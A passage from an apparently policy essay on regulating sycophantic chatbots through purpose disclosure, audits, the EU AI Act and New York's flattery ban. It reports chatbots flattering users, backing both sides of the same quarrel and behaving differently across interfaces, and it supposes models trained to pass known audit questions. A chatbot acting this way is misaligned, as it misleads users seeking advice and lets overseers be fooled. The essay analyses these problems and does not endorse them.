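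Such a rule would be harder to write for ordinary chatbots than for campaigns. A commercial chatbot's instructions can run to many pages, and few users would read them. A company could summarize the chatbot's purpose as "to be helpful", which would be true but wouldn't help users. Disclosure would also often fail to reveal sycophancy. The man who shouted at his sister could read all of the chatbot's instructions and find nothing about taking his side.

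A purpose notice also puts persuaders with a good cause at a disadvantage. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people and build support during a crisis. A health service whose chatbot openly encouraged vaccination could lose some influence and goodwill. That loss may be justified for the sake of honesty, but it gives operators a motive to describe persuasion as information. The rule would need a definition of persuasion that a regulator could apply both to a chatbot urging patients to finish their antibiotics and to one seeking votes.

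### Auditing what it does

Audits could catch a misleading statement of purpose or an unintended bias. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a California law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. A similar audit of moral advice could measure how often a chatbot approves of what users have done, and whether it backs both sides of the same quarrel.

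Even without an agreed set of right answers to moral questions, auditors can catch a chatbot that backs both sides of a quarrel. But this test would catch only one kind of bias, because a chatbot could pass by always siding with men, or with parents against their children.

Auditors would also have to test the product that people use. In the tests by Klem and Peters, DeepSeek backed both sides of a quarrel about twice as often through its developer interface as on its website, so an audit of one would have badly misrepresented the other. Companies update their models often, so a yearly audit could be out of date within weeks, and a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. Random checks during the year would help with both problems, but they would cost more and regulators would need continuing access.

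The AI Act's provisions besides Article 50 don't fill this gap. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that talks someone out of an apology would probably fall well short of that. The Act's rule on AI literacy covers the staff of companies that provide or use AI, not the public who ask it for advice. The EU softened that rule in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, where previously they had to ensure it.

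### Limiting flattery

The most direct approach is to regulate what the chatbot says. New York's S9051B bans flattery and sycophancy toward minors. The experiments give some support for this, since replacing an affirming chatbot with a critical one changed how people judged their own quarrels much more than any warning did.

But sycophancy is hard to define in a way that a court could apply. Telling a girl that she was right to report a bully is not sycophantic if she *was* right. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covered outputs that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety. That wording would cover a chatbot that praised a teenager's dangerous diet, but perhaps not one that assured him he owed his sister no apology. Fox Rothschild's summary of the version that passed mentions no such condition. A broader ban would cover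 more of the harm, but a cautious company might then make its chatbot withhold deserved reassurance from children.

A numerical limit would avoid arguments about single replies, but it could make the advice worse. Suppose a regulator barred chatbots from endorsing users' actions more often than people do, which was 39% of the time in the advice requests that Cheng and colleagues studied. A chatbot could comply by approving of 39% of users at random. It would then approve of people in the wrong as often as people in the right, so its likelihood ratio would be 0.39/0.39, or 1, and its approval would be no evidence that a user was in the right. The typical sycophantic chatbot in the earlier calculation, with a ratio of 1.76, would be a better adviser. A useful limit would have to apply to approval of people who were in the wrong, so someone would have to judge which users those were.

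In the United States, companies could also argue that a ban on certain outputs restricts speech, which the Constitution protects more strongly than most countries' laws do. Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Enforcing a rule for minors means checking the age of every user, including adults, and some people would rather not give that information to a company they also tell about their quarrels.

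Extending the limit to adults would avoid the age checks but raise the question of whether the state should decide how much reassurance they may hear. Companies could instead offer a less flattering setting, but users would have to choose it, and people tend to trust and prefer chatbots that agree with them.
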